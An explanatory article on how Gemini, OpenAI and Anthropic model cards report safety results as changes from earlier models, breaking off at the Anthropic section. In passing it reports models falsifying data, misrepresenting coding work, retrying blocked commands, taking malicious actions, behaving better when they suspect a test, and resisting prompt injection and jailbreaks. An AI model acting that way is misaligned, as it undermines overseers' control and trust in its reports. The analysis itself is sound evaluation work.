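# Safety results reported as changes from a previous model, and what they tell outsiders about frontier AI releases

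## What does it mean to report a safety result as a change?

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety before release and publish some of the results in a model card, also called a system card, which describes the model's purpose, limits and test performance. Many of these safety results are comparisons with a previous model, called the comparison model. For example, a company may write that the new model broke the company's rules less often than the previous one, by some number of points or per cent, or that the two behave about the same, instead of writing that the new model broke the rules in 6 of every 100 test answers.

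A safety result reported as a change can be accurate without showing how often the new model fails. A model with "50% fewer violations" than its predecessor could fail once in ten answers or once in ten thousand.

### Model cards and their readers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They suggested that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a record of one or two pages with its test results and intended uses. They asked developers to explain their choice of measures, state any cut-off they applied, and give confidence intervals (the margin of error around a result) where possible. One of their two worked examples compares versions 1 and 5 of a program that scores online comments for toxicity, so that readers can see how badly version 1 handled words like "gay" and "lesbian" and how much version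 5 improved.

Cards now vary widely in length. Google DeepMind still describes them as "simple, structured overviews" on its *Model cards* page, while OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is more than ten thousand words long.

Governments are one audience for model cards. Fortune (2025) reports that Google signed up to a G7 code that asks companies to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Journalists and governance specialists read the cards to see whether companies keep such promises. When Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported that at least one expert found its safety information "meager", though Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was inaccurate. Business customers read the cards before building on a model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025)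 addresses such developers directly. Academics use the cards as a source of data. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, awards or withholds points for each item that Google discloses. Independent testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own experiments and can compare their results with the company's.

Most of the other readers cannot repeat the tests, so they depend on what the developer chose to publish. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that a model card is only as useful as its maker is honest, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, intentional or not.

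### Where the number comes from

To produce a safety result, a developer runs the model on a test set of prompts or tasks. A grader then decides whether each answer breaks the developer's safety policy. The grader can be a person, but it is usually a program, typically a language model. eWeek uses the trade term "autograder" in describing OpenAI's public page of safety scores. The violation rate is the share of answers that the grader marks as breaking the policy. Some companies instead publish the share that pass, so a violation rate of 3% would appear as a pass rate of 97%.

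Every step in measuring a safety result involves a choice that affects the number, starting with the prompts. The main content tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use difficult conversations modelled on real ones. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, because its older tests had become "saturated", meaning that models scored so well that the tests no longer showed much difference between them. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic. It also runs these tests without the additional filters that protect the product in use.

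The length of the exchange also matters. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes single-turn tests, in which the grader looks at one reply to one message. OpenAI adds long simulated conversations on subjects such as self-harm, where a model has many more chances to go wrong, and reports the share of all the model's messages that comply. The two rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable.

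Graders sometimes wrongly mark acceptable answers as violations. When the violation rate is low, these false positives can make up a large part of it.

Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to favor comparisons. If a company picks its prompts for difficulty, a violation rate of 12% is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see violations. But if two models face the same prompts and the same grader, the test's peculiarities affect both, so the gap between their scores is meaningful. OpenAI includes scores for earlier models to show "relative performance", and it advises against comparing them with scores in older cards because the policies, graders and test sets have since changed. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't justify leaving out the rates. Developers should print them with a warning, as OpenAI often does.

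### One result, several ways to write it

Suppose a developer gives the same 1,000 prompts to an old model and a new one. The grader marks 100 of the old model's answers as violations and 50 of the new model's.

The absolute rate is the violation rate of one model taken by itself: 10% for the old model, 5% for the new. The percentage-point change is the new rate minus the old one, so the developer can write that violations fell by 5 points. The relative change divides that difference by the old rate:

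(5% − 10%) / 10% = −50%

So the developer can also write that violations fell by 50%, or that they halved. All of these describe the same 50 answers. A developer who wants good publicity will know that "halved" sounds like a much bigger change than "down 5 points".

Loose wording makes reported changes harder to interpret. "Violations fell 5%" could mean a fall from 10% to 5% or, read strictly as a relative change, from 10% to 9.5%. The word "absolute" can also mislead. In its recent model cards, Google describes its scores as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", meaning a change in percentage points rather than the absolute rate.

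The relative change also depends on whether passes or failures are counted. In the invented case, the pass rate rose from 90% to 95%. The point change is still 5, with the sign reversed, but the relative change is smaller, a rise of about 5.6%. The difference can also be large in real results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of one type of attack, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, against 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In relative terms, it is correct to say either that the rate of successful defences rose by less than 4% or that the rate of successful attacks fell by about 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

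### Four kinds of statement

Developers' published comparisons come in four kinds, which differ in how much a reader can recover from them.

The most informative reports give the rates for both models. OpenAI set Astra and Sol to work in simulated offices, with email, browsers and sales software, and counted the tasks that ended in an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. Sol's rate was 18.8% and Astra's was 3.4%. When OpenAI also gave the models its written policy on when to stop and ask the user, as it does by default in its products, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Readers can calculate the changes from these rates, and can also see that the policy greatly lowered Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's, which the changes alone would hide. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic also prints a margin of error with the rate (98.76% harmless responses, plus or minus 0.29)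 and includes a row for the previous model beneath it.

Other statements give only the change in percentage points. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a text safety result of "+1.17pp" against Gemini 3.6 Flash and notes that lower is better. The new model therefore did slightly worse, but the card does not give the older model's score.

Some developers report only the relative change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the day of Astra's release, says that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. According to the full system card, an automated monitor flagged 73 of Sol's 54,218 tasks (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). That is a relative fall of 53%, or about 0.07 percentage points. The summary's wording would fit a drop from 40% to 20% equally well,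 so including the actual rates would have reassured readers.

The least informative comparisons give no number. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for a model that helps robots interpret their surroundings, reports in one sentence that the model "performs similarly to Gemini 3.5 Flash" in complying with the company's content rules, without giving a rate or a point change. "Similarly" might mean that the two scores were identical, that they differed by less than the test's margin of error, or that someone at Google thought the gap was too small to matter. The word can cover a nonzero change, since Google DeepMind also uses it for Gemini 3.7 Flash as a whole, including the rise of 1.17 points. The summary that opens Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also calls the model's conduct in longer conversations "in line with" that of Opus 4.8. Such a phrase is less of a problem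 in a summary, because the body of the document can supply the figures.

### Better, how often, and good enough

Readers of these statements tend to confuse three questions: whether the new model is better than the old one, how often it fails, and whether that failure rate is acceptable. The table shows what readers can learn about each from the invented result, depending on how the developer words it.

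| What the developer publishes | Is the new model better? | How often does it fail? | Is that acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates: "10% before, 5% now" | Yes, on this test | 5% of the time, on this test | Readers can hold 5% against a standard, if they have one |
| Point change only: "down 5 points" | Yes, on this test | Unknown, though the old rate must have been at least 5% | No basis for judging |
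| Relative change only: "50% fewer" | Yes, on this test, but by an unknown amount | Unknown | No basis for judging |
| Words only: "safer than the last model" | Yes, if readers trust the wording | Unknown | No basis for judging |

**Is it better?** All four kinds of statement address this, but only for the test used. OpenAI measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules) with a fixed set of attacks designed to break its earlier models. It says those models should be expected to do badly on them. Some of Astra's lead on that test therefore comes from how the company chose the prompts. An overall improvement can also include a decline in one area. In the coding simulation, Astra drew fewer flags in total but more for searching for passwords and access keys. A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero, so a lower rate is good news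 only if the model hasn't also begun refusing harmless questions.

To know how often a model fails, a reader needs an absolute rate, and even that rate applies only to the test that produced it. One of OpenAI's tests gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every such boundary in real use. The UK institute's findings, which OpenAI summarises in the same card, support that caution. In simulated security challenges whose instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did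 so in 2 of 500. OpenAI's summary describes Astra as "better aligned than Sol", but a reader could not infer the 12% rate from that comparison.

**Is that acceptable?** A failure rate can't settle this by itself, because the answer also depends on how bad the failures are, how many people use the model, and what other safeguards would catch a bad answer before it reaches the user. Giving usable instructions for making nerve gas 1% of the time is far worse than using mild profanity 1% of the time. OpenAI accounts for severity by grading misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Flags at levels 1 and 2 were far more common than the serious ones, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

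Someone also has to decide how much failure is too much. Developers set such limits for themselves as launch thresholds, the levels of safety performance they require before releasing a model. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, but doesn't give the thresholds or the model's scores. Readers learn that Google considered the model acceptable on child safety, but a regulator or parent who would set a different threshold can't tell whether the model would meet it.

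## What do Google's Gemini model cards report?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes model cards for Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. The two main lines are Pro, which is more capable, and Flash, which is faster and cheaper. Eight cards for these lines, dated from June 2025 to September 2026, each contain a short table of content-safety results. Every figure in those tables is a change from an earlier Gemini model, and the cards report 24 changes in violation rates but none of the rates themselves.

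### The five rows of the safety table

Google's tests check answers against Gemini's safety policies, which Google DeepMind lists in the Gemini 3 Pro card. The policies cover six kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The list is hard to find from the newer cards because each refers readers to the one before. A reader who starts with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) has to go back through the cards for 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash to reach it.

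The first three rows of the table give changes in the violation rate. "Text to text safety" covers written answers to written prompts, "multilingual safety" covers several languages, and "image to text safety" covers written answers to prompts that include a picture. Each row combines all six kinds of content into one number. A rise of one point could come from racier fiction or from more encouragement of suicide, and the table doesn't show which. Google also doesn't state the number of prompts in each test, the languages covered or the margin of error.

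The fourth row, tone, measures how the model sounds when it declines a request. Google had a reason to track this, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) admits that the model can come across as "preachy".

The fifth row checks for excessive caution. In the 2.5 Flash card, it measured "instruction following", the model's ability to do as the user asks while remaining safe. Google replaced this measure with "unjustified refusals" starting with the Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025. The new measure uses borderline prompts, which may sound risky but which the model should answer, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

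### The published changes

The table below collects the three violation rows, in percentage points. A minus sign means fewer violations. The figures for the other releases come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), and from the 3.7 Flash card.

| New model | Card date | Comparison model | Text | Multilingual | Image |
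|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 |
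| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 |

Ten of the 24 figures are rises, ten are falls and four show no change. Google changes its tests between cards, so adding up each column can mislead readers about how much a line of models has changed overall.

The largest rises belong to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google tested two versions of it against 2.0 Flash: a preview from April 2025 and the version for general release. The preview's changes were +4.1 for text, −0.49 for multilingual and +9.6 for images, so on all three tests the general release did worse than the preview. (The figures come from the June version of the card. On its index page, Google DeepMind lists a later revision, dated 26 September 2025.)

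Google explains that it trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to answer prompts that earlier models may have been wrong to refuse. The 33.5-point rise in the instruction-following score supports this. A model that takes on more borderline requests will probably get some of them wrong. Without the rates, though, readers can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Going from 1% to 9.7% would be a much worse trade-off for helpfulness than going from 30% to 38.7%.

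The image row shows no change for four consecutive Flash releases. These models may almost never break the policies when they answer questions about pictures, in which case no change is excellent news. Or each model may break them about as often as the last, at a rate that Google would like to lower. A published violation rate would show which explanation is right.

The two remaining rows help with interpreting the first three.

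| New model | Tone (higher is better) | Unjustified refusals (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +12.7 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.02 | −0.08 |

Gemini 3 Flash had fewer text and image violations than 2.5 Flash and made far fewer unjustified refusals. This is the best combination in the tables, and it shows that a developer can sometimes make a model safer without making it less helpful. Gemini 3 Pro's text violations fell by 10.4 points, but its unjustified refusals rose by 3.7 points, so some of the improvement may have come from refusing more often.

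Each of the last four Flash models also refused slightly more borderline prompts than the one before. Google describes unjustified refusals as "low" in all four cards. That may well be true, but the cards contain no refusal rate that would let a reader check.

### Problems in reading the figures

In June 2025 Google explained that a decrease on the safety tests meant a lower violation rate and an increase meant a higher one. The Gemini 3 Pro card has no such explanation for the violation rows. Its −10.4% was the largest fall in a violation rate in any of the eight cards, but Google DeepMind describes the scores there as increases or decreases "in performance", which would normally make a negative number a bad result.

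Readers of the Gemini 3 Pro card had to rely on colour, with green for improvements and red for regressions, and on the label "non-egregious" beside the figures that had got worse. Colour is a poor way to show whether a change is an improvement, because it can be lost when the table is copied into a spreadsheet or printed in black and white, and many colour-blind readers can't tell red from green. Google DeepMind also describes the colours inconsistently in the 3.5 Flash card. In the main text, improvements are blue and regressions are orange, but in the footnote to the table they are green and yellow.

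The refusals row was even harder to read. Its title suggests a count of refusals, where lower would be better, but Google describes it as measuring the "model's ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which suggests that higher would be better. Google DeepMind dealt with both problems in July 2026 by printing "lower is better" or "higher is better" beside every figure in the 3.6 Flash card.

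That card also has a column headed "percentage point increase/decrease". Google had previously used the phrase "absolute percentage increase or decrease", with an ordinary per cent sign after each number, which is easy to misread as a relative change. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents, published this mistake in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), whose AI-generated summary describes the preview as producing "4.1% more unsafe text" than its predecessor. Google had reported a rise of 4.1 percentage points, which would be a 41% increase if the old rate was 10%. In August 2026 Google began writing "pp" after the numbers, which should prevent most such errors.

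Some mistakes have lasted longer. The footnote on tone in the 3.1 Pro card names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison model, although the column heading names Gemini 3 Pro. The footnotes for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash both name Gemini 3 Flash, which is several releases older. These names are probably left over from older cards, and the headings are probably right, since Google's written summaries name the same models as the headings. Still, a company should be especially careful to name the right comparison model in a table that consists entirely of comparisons.

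### Google's summaries of its own results

Above each table Google summarizes the results in a sentence or two, and these summaries don't follow a consistent standard. In the 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind writes that the model "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety and tone, although violation rates rose in two of the three rows. The changes are all tiny, and their simple average is a fall of 0.04 points, so "outperforms" is defensible only if a difference that small is meaningful. Google seems unsure, because it adds in the same paragraph that the results were "consistent with the original Gemini 3.0 Pro safety assessment". The AI commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, more accurately called the safety numbers "a wash".

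Google used the same word for Gemini 3 Pro, whose multilingual and image rows had also risen. It had a stronger case there, because the text row fell by 10.4 points and the largest rise was 3.1. Whether the fall outweighs the rises depends on how people use the model. A company building a photo-captioning tool, for example, would care more about the image row.

The summaries also describe bad results in milder terms than good results of similar size. When the multilingual figure fell by 5.45 points in July 2026, Google wrote that Gemini 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor on multilingual safety. When the figure rose by 5.4 points in September, Google DeepMind wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly", and that the model performed "similarly" to its predecessor overall. That rise was the largest in any violation row since Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Google did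 point out this regression in the text above the table, which it hadn't done for the rises in the two Pro cards.

"Slightly" might be accurate, depending on how often Gemini 3.7 Flash broke the policies on this test. If it did so in 50% of its answers, an increase of 5.4 points would be modest, but if it did so in 2%, the new model would be failing almost four times as often. Google knows the earlier rate, and people who use Gemini in Hindi or Portuguese have an interest in knowing it too.

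Very small changes are also hard to interpret. Google writes in the cards that it expects "variation" in its automated results, but it doesn't say how much. If running the same test twice on the same model can move the score by half a point, none of the three violation figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro is evidence of a real change. Google reports these figures to two decimal places but hasn't shown that the test is that precise.

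### Capability scores in the same cards

The cards give far more information about each model's performance at tasks such as programming than about its safety results. In the 3.6 Flash card, Google DeepMind reports that the new model scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, compared with 37% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 67% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Readers can see that the new model improved by 12 points, still fails about half the tasks and does considerably worse than a competitor. The safety table's format would have shown only the improvement, as "+12pp".

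Google sometimes gives absolute scores even when they are unflattering. The 2.5 Flash card reports that the model answered 26.9% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 29.9% for the older 2.0 Flash. Google also says in the card that it averaged several trials on the smaller capability tests to reduce random variation, but it gives no comparable detail about the safety tests.

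Google says its safety tests keep changing, which makes rates from different model cards hard to compare. This is the usual argument for reporting only changes. In the 2.5 Flash card, Google attaches nearly the same warning to its capability results but still prints the absolute scores. It could also print absolute safety rates with a warning.

Google has a better argument for leaving rival companies out of its safety comparisons. Many capability tests are public, so Google can copy a competitor's published score. But Google's safety tests use its own prompts and policies, and a rival that permits more explicit fiction would score badly on them without necessarily being more dangerous. Google could still print the rates of its own two models side by side.

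Google does publish raw results from its tests of dangerous capabilities, which it uses to judge whether a model has reached a critical capability level. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of hacking tests and none of 13 in a newer set. The same document gives no figure for how often the model produces hate speech.

The five rows also leave out the two main risks that Google names in the Gemini 3 Pro card, which are jailbreaks and a possible decline in the model's behaviour over long conversations. Google writes that resistance to jailbreaks had "improved compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro" but remained an open research problem, and it gives no number.

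### Manual review, red teaming and launch thresholds

Google's staff also read answers that the automated grader has flagged, looking for egregious or dangerous material. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found that nearly all the "losses" were false positives or mild violations. The mild violations came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. This helps readers interpret the rise of 8.7 points, because hateful content in a novel is less alarming than instructions for violence.

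Later cards give only a shorter version of the finding, that losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". All seven use the same sentence, including the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which shows no increase in any of the three violation rows. Google doesn't define "egregious", and "overwhelmingly" allows for a few real, serious violations. Counts would be much more useful. If reviewers found 150 false positives, 49 mild violations and one serious violation among 200 flagged answers, Google could report those numbers in one line.

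The review also can't correct the published change unless Google's reviewers check both models' flagged answers. An automated grader that wrongly flags harmless answers will do so for both models, so removing the errors from only the new model's total would make the new model look better than it is. Google doesn't say whether its reviewers check the old model's flagged answers, and it doesn't publish a corrected figure.

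A second check is human red teaming, in which specialists outside the model's development team try to make the model break its rules. They have some independence, but they still work for Google or on its behalf. Google reports their findings in words. The 3.8 Flash card describes content safety as "similar or improved" compared with 3.7 Flash, even though the automated multilingual test in the same card shows a rise of 5.4 points. According to the recent Flash cards, the red teams also looked for problems outside the written policies, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison, and found "no egregious concerns".

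The 2.5 Flash card contains a similar mismatch. The automated tests showed rises of 8.7 and 12.9 points. Google also ran what it called assurance evaluations, using prompts hidden from the development team, and evaluators outside that team found "similar safety performance compared to Gemini 2.0 Flash". Both findings could be right, for example if the hidden prompts concentrated on serious harms and the automated ones caught mostly mild violations. But hidden prompts are the stronger test, since developers can't tune the model to pass them, so it is a pity that Google reported this result without a number.

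The cards mention launch thresholds for child safety but not for the other five kinds of content. Every card from Gemini 3 Pro onwards contains the same statement as the 3.7 Flash card, that the model met the thresholds, but none gives their values. Google says only that expert teams developed them. Seven passes in a row don't show how easily the models met the thresholds or whether Google has changed them.

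### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026 Google published much more about the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, its first new flagship model since the Gemini 3 series. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model card is 14 pages long and the accompanying safety report is 217. The Gemini 3 Flash card was five pages long.

Severe risks take up most of the extra space in the first half of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with about 80 pages on subjects such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and people losing control of AI systems. The report has separate sections on outside testing for the first three, and others on how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Google had already published separate reports on severe risks, including one for Gemini 3 Pro, but it says it has substantially expanded some of its assessments because frontier models are advancing so quickly.

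The table sorts the everyday safety results by form, as thezvi and Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarize them. Summaries often drop figures, so the full report may give rates for some of the comparisons that appear here only in words.

| Measure | Result for Argon | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Following malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails | 0.7% of cases | Absolute rate |
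| Hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) | Down by more than two thirds | Relative change |
| Child sexual abuse material and other forbidden content | Better than Gemini 3.1 Pro | Words only |
| Requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Blocks more than earlier models | Words only |
| Pressing on with tasks that can't be done | Less common | Words only |
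| Red teaming | "Satisfied required launch thresholds" | A pass, without a value |

The earlier Gemini tables lacked results like the 0.7% figure, which means that roughly one hidden instruction in 140 succeeded in Google's tests. A business that wants an AI agent to read its incoming email can decide that this rate is too high and require a person to approve any payment the agent tries to make. The figure still depends on the attacks that Google chose. OpenAI's 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different test, so it doesn't prove that Astra is more resistant.

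The hallucination result is less useful, because a doctor or a lawyer would need to know how often Argon still makes things up.

Argon's card still has scores for safety, tone and refusals, which thezvi sums up as "number is better". He often had no way to interpret the scores in the long report. More absolute figures won't help readers much if Google doesn't explain what the test involved and what counts as a good score. He also suspects spin in the comparisons, because Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with 3.1 Pro, and he thinks it picks whichever one Argon beats. He thinks the clearest case is the results for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

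Google reports Argon's capability results alongside rivals' scores, as it did in the earlier cards. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Argon scored 19.6% on a test of legal work and GPT-6 Astra scored 5.4%. Google's table also shows Astra ahead by 10.5 points on two technical tests.

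## How do other developers report the same results?

OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish the kind of rate that Google leaves out of its Gemini safety tables. In their model cards, they tend to give scores for both the new model and an older one on the same test. They report the number of prompts and the margin of error less consistently. In public announcements, they often replace the rates with a ratio or an adjective.

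### OpenAI's difficult conversations

OpenAI's main test for harmful content is a set of difficult conversations sorted into categories such as hate and self-harm. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has scores for seven models in eight categories. GPT-5.6 comes in three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers for two of these models and for GPT-5.5, the previous release.

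| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 94.0 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Extremism | 92.5 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| Hate | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 91.7 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 70.8 | 58.5 |
| Sexual content | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 |

Readers can learn much more from this table than from Google's tables, which combine six kinds of content into one figure. Sol's violation rate for gore rose from 20% to 29.2%, while the rates for all other categories changed by less than 4 points. OpenAI says the new models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore. Readers can check that claim against the scores and decide how much the exception bothers them. OpenAI defines gore narrowly, as graphic or gratuitous content, and counts help with actual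 violence in another category.

OpenAI builds this test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so it can be used to check whether a new model has improved on those weak points, but not to predict how often the model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI takes the same approach to factual errors, using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, and it expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

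The GPT-5.6 card also shows how large the gap between difficult and ordinary conversations can be. To forecast how often Sol would break the rules in ordinary use, OpenAI took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It had Sol write a new final reply to each one, and a program labelled the replies that broke a policy. Sol broke the rules on sexual content in 5.2% of its answers on the difficult conversations and 0.07% in the simulation of ordinary use, which is more than 70 times lower.

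The two tests even gave opposite results for sexual content. Sol's violation rate was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's on the difficult conversations (5.2% against 5.6%) but higher in the simulation. The first difference may well be due to chance. The second was one of only two changes in the simulation that OpenAI considered statistically significant, although OpenAI used a lenient standard and didn't correct for checking many categories. A better score on difficult prompts therefore doesn't guarantee fewer violations in practice.

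OpenAI's description of the second change is a good example for other developers. OpenAI writes that such content "increased by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%", which gives readers the relative change and both rates. Readers can then work out that the increase amounts to one extra violation in every 5,000 replies. OpenAI is a little less careful with the other significant change, a fall in bad responses on mental health of "roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%". Those two rates give a fall of a third, so OpenAI presumably calculated the 40% before rounding. Reporting very low rates with an extra digit would reduce this kind of mismatch.

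OpenAI warns that the automated labels behind its forecasts may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It checked the forecasting method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with the model's real traffic, and the typical simulated rate was off by a factor of 1.2. It couldn't check the forecast it had made before GPT-5.5's release, because it had changed the method too much since then.

OpenAI doesn't state how many difficult conversations each category contains, but readers can infer likely totals from the scores. All seven gore scores, which OpenAI gives to three decimal places, match fractions of 65, and no smaller number fits. The extremism scores fit 53 in the same way. If those are the true totals, Sol gave 19 bad answers on gore and GPT-5.5 gave 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Luna's 27 is harder to attribute to chance. Sol's gain of 3.7 points on extremism would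 amount to two conversations. OpenAI could spare readers this guesswork by adding a column of totals to the table.

### What OpenAI publishes with each result

The next table covers five results from OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Two come from tests for harmful content, which use difficult conversations and jailbreak prompts, and the other three concern deception or unauthorised action. The table draws on the cards' text and tables but not their charts.

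| Result | New model's rate | Earlier model's rate | Number of cases | Error interval | Changes to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol: difficult conversations | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Astra: jailbreak prompts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None mentioned |
| Astra: misbehaviour in simulated coding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Astra: response to a blocked command | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
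| Astra: falsified data labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None mentioned |

OpenAI gives both rates every time, but none of the five results is complete. Its notes about changes to the tests vary in importance. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that it merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed its "violence" category "gore" without changing the test. Without this explanation, anyone comparing that card with an older one would think a category had vanished. For the coding simulation, OpenAI says it now tracks 11 kinds of misbehaviour instead of 6.

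Google's Gemini tables have no error intervals, and OpenAI's jailbreak results show why those intervals matter. OpenAI tried to talk its models into helping with hacking and counted the attacks that each model refused. GPT-5.5 refused 57.0% (with a 95% confidence interval of 51.9 to 62.1), Sol refused 59.0% (53.9 to 64.1) and Astra refused 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4). The first two intervals mostly overlap, so Sol's 2-point lead over GPT-5.5 is very weak evidence of progress, while Astra's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

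OpenAI designed these attacks to beat its earlier models, but it also checked whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar ones. It did this by generating half of the attacks with a program it hadn't used in Astra's training.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model checks certain commands and blocks the unsafe ones. The blocked-command test begins just after that model has blocked a command. The tested model fails if it tries much the same thing again or looks for a way around the block. OpenAI reports that Sol failed 5% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying, and that Astra never failed.

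Later in September, OpenAI revised this test slightly and ran it again. Sol now failed 7.3% of the time, and Astra still never failed. Because OpenAI published the rates, readers can see that Astra's score stayed the same and Sol's got worse. If it had published only the changes, readers would have seen Astra's advantage grow from 5 to 7.3 points and might have concluded that Astra had improved. OpenAI also records the revision in a dated log at the top of the card, along with other updates, such as a correction to Astra's scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly.

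Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, supplied the result on falsified labels. It gave the models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified the data. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). Because OpenAI gives the counts, readers can calculate the margin of error. For Sol, the range is about 27% to 46%, so the difference between the models is real on this task.

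Apollo still doesn't regard the low rates it found as substantial evidence that Astra is well behaved. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in about half the samples, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Changing how the numbers are reported can't fix that problem, but OpenAI was right to print the warning beside them.

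OpenAI sometimes reports ratios even in the full card. It writes that Sol misrepresented its coding work at four times Astra's rate, and failed to admit that a search tool was unavailable at ten times Astra's rate. A chart accompanies each claim, but the text doesn't give the rates themselves. A company would want to know them before deciding whether to check its coding agent's reports by hand.

OpenAI's wording is no more precise than Google's. OpenAI tested whether its models would avoid overwriting a user's data during a task, and it calls Sol's score of 0.83 "slightly below" GPT-5.5's 0.88. That 5-point drop is close to the 5.4-point rise in violations that Google also described as slight. Unlike Google's readers, OpenAI's can see that the failure rate rose from 12% to 17% and judge for themselves whether the change is slight.

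### Anthropic's rates and summaries

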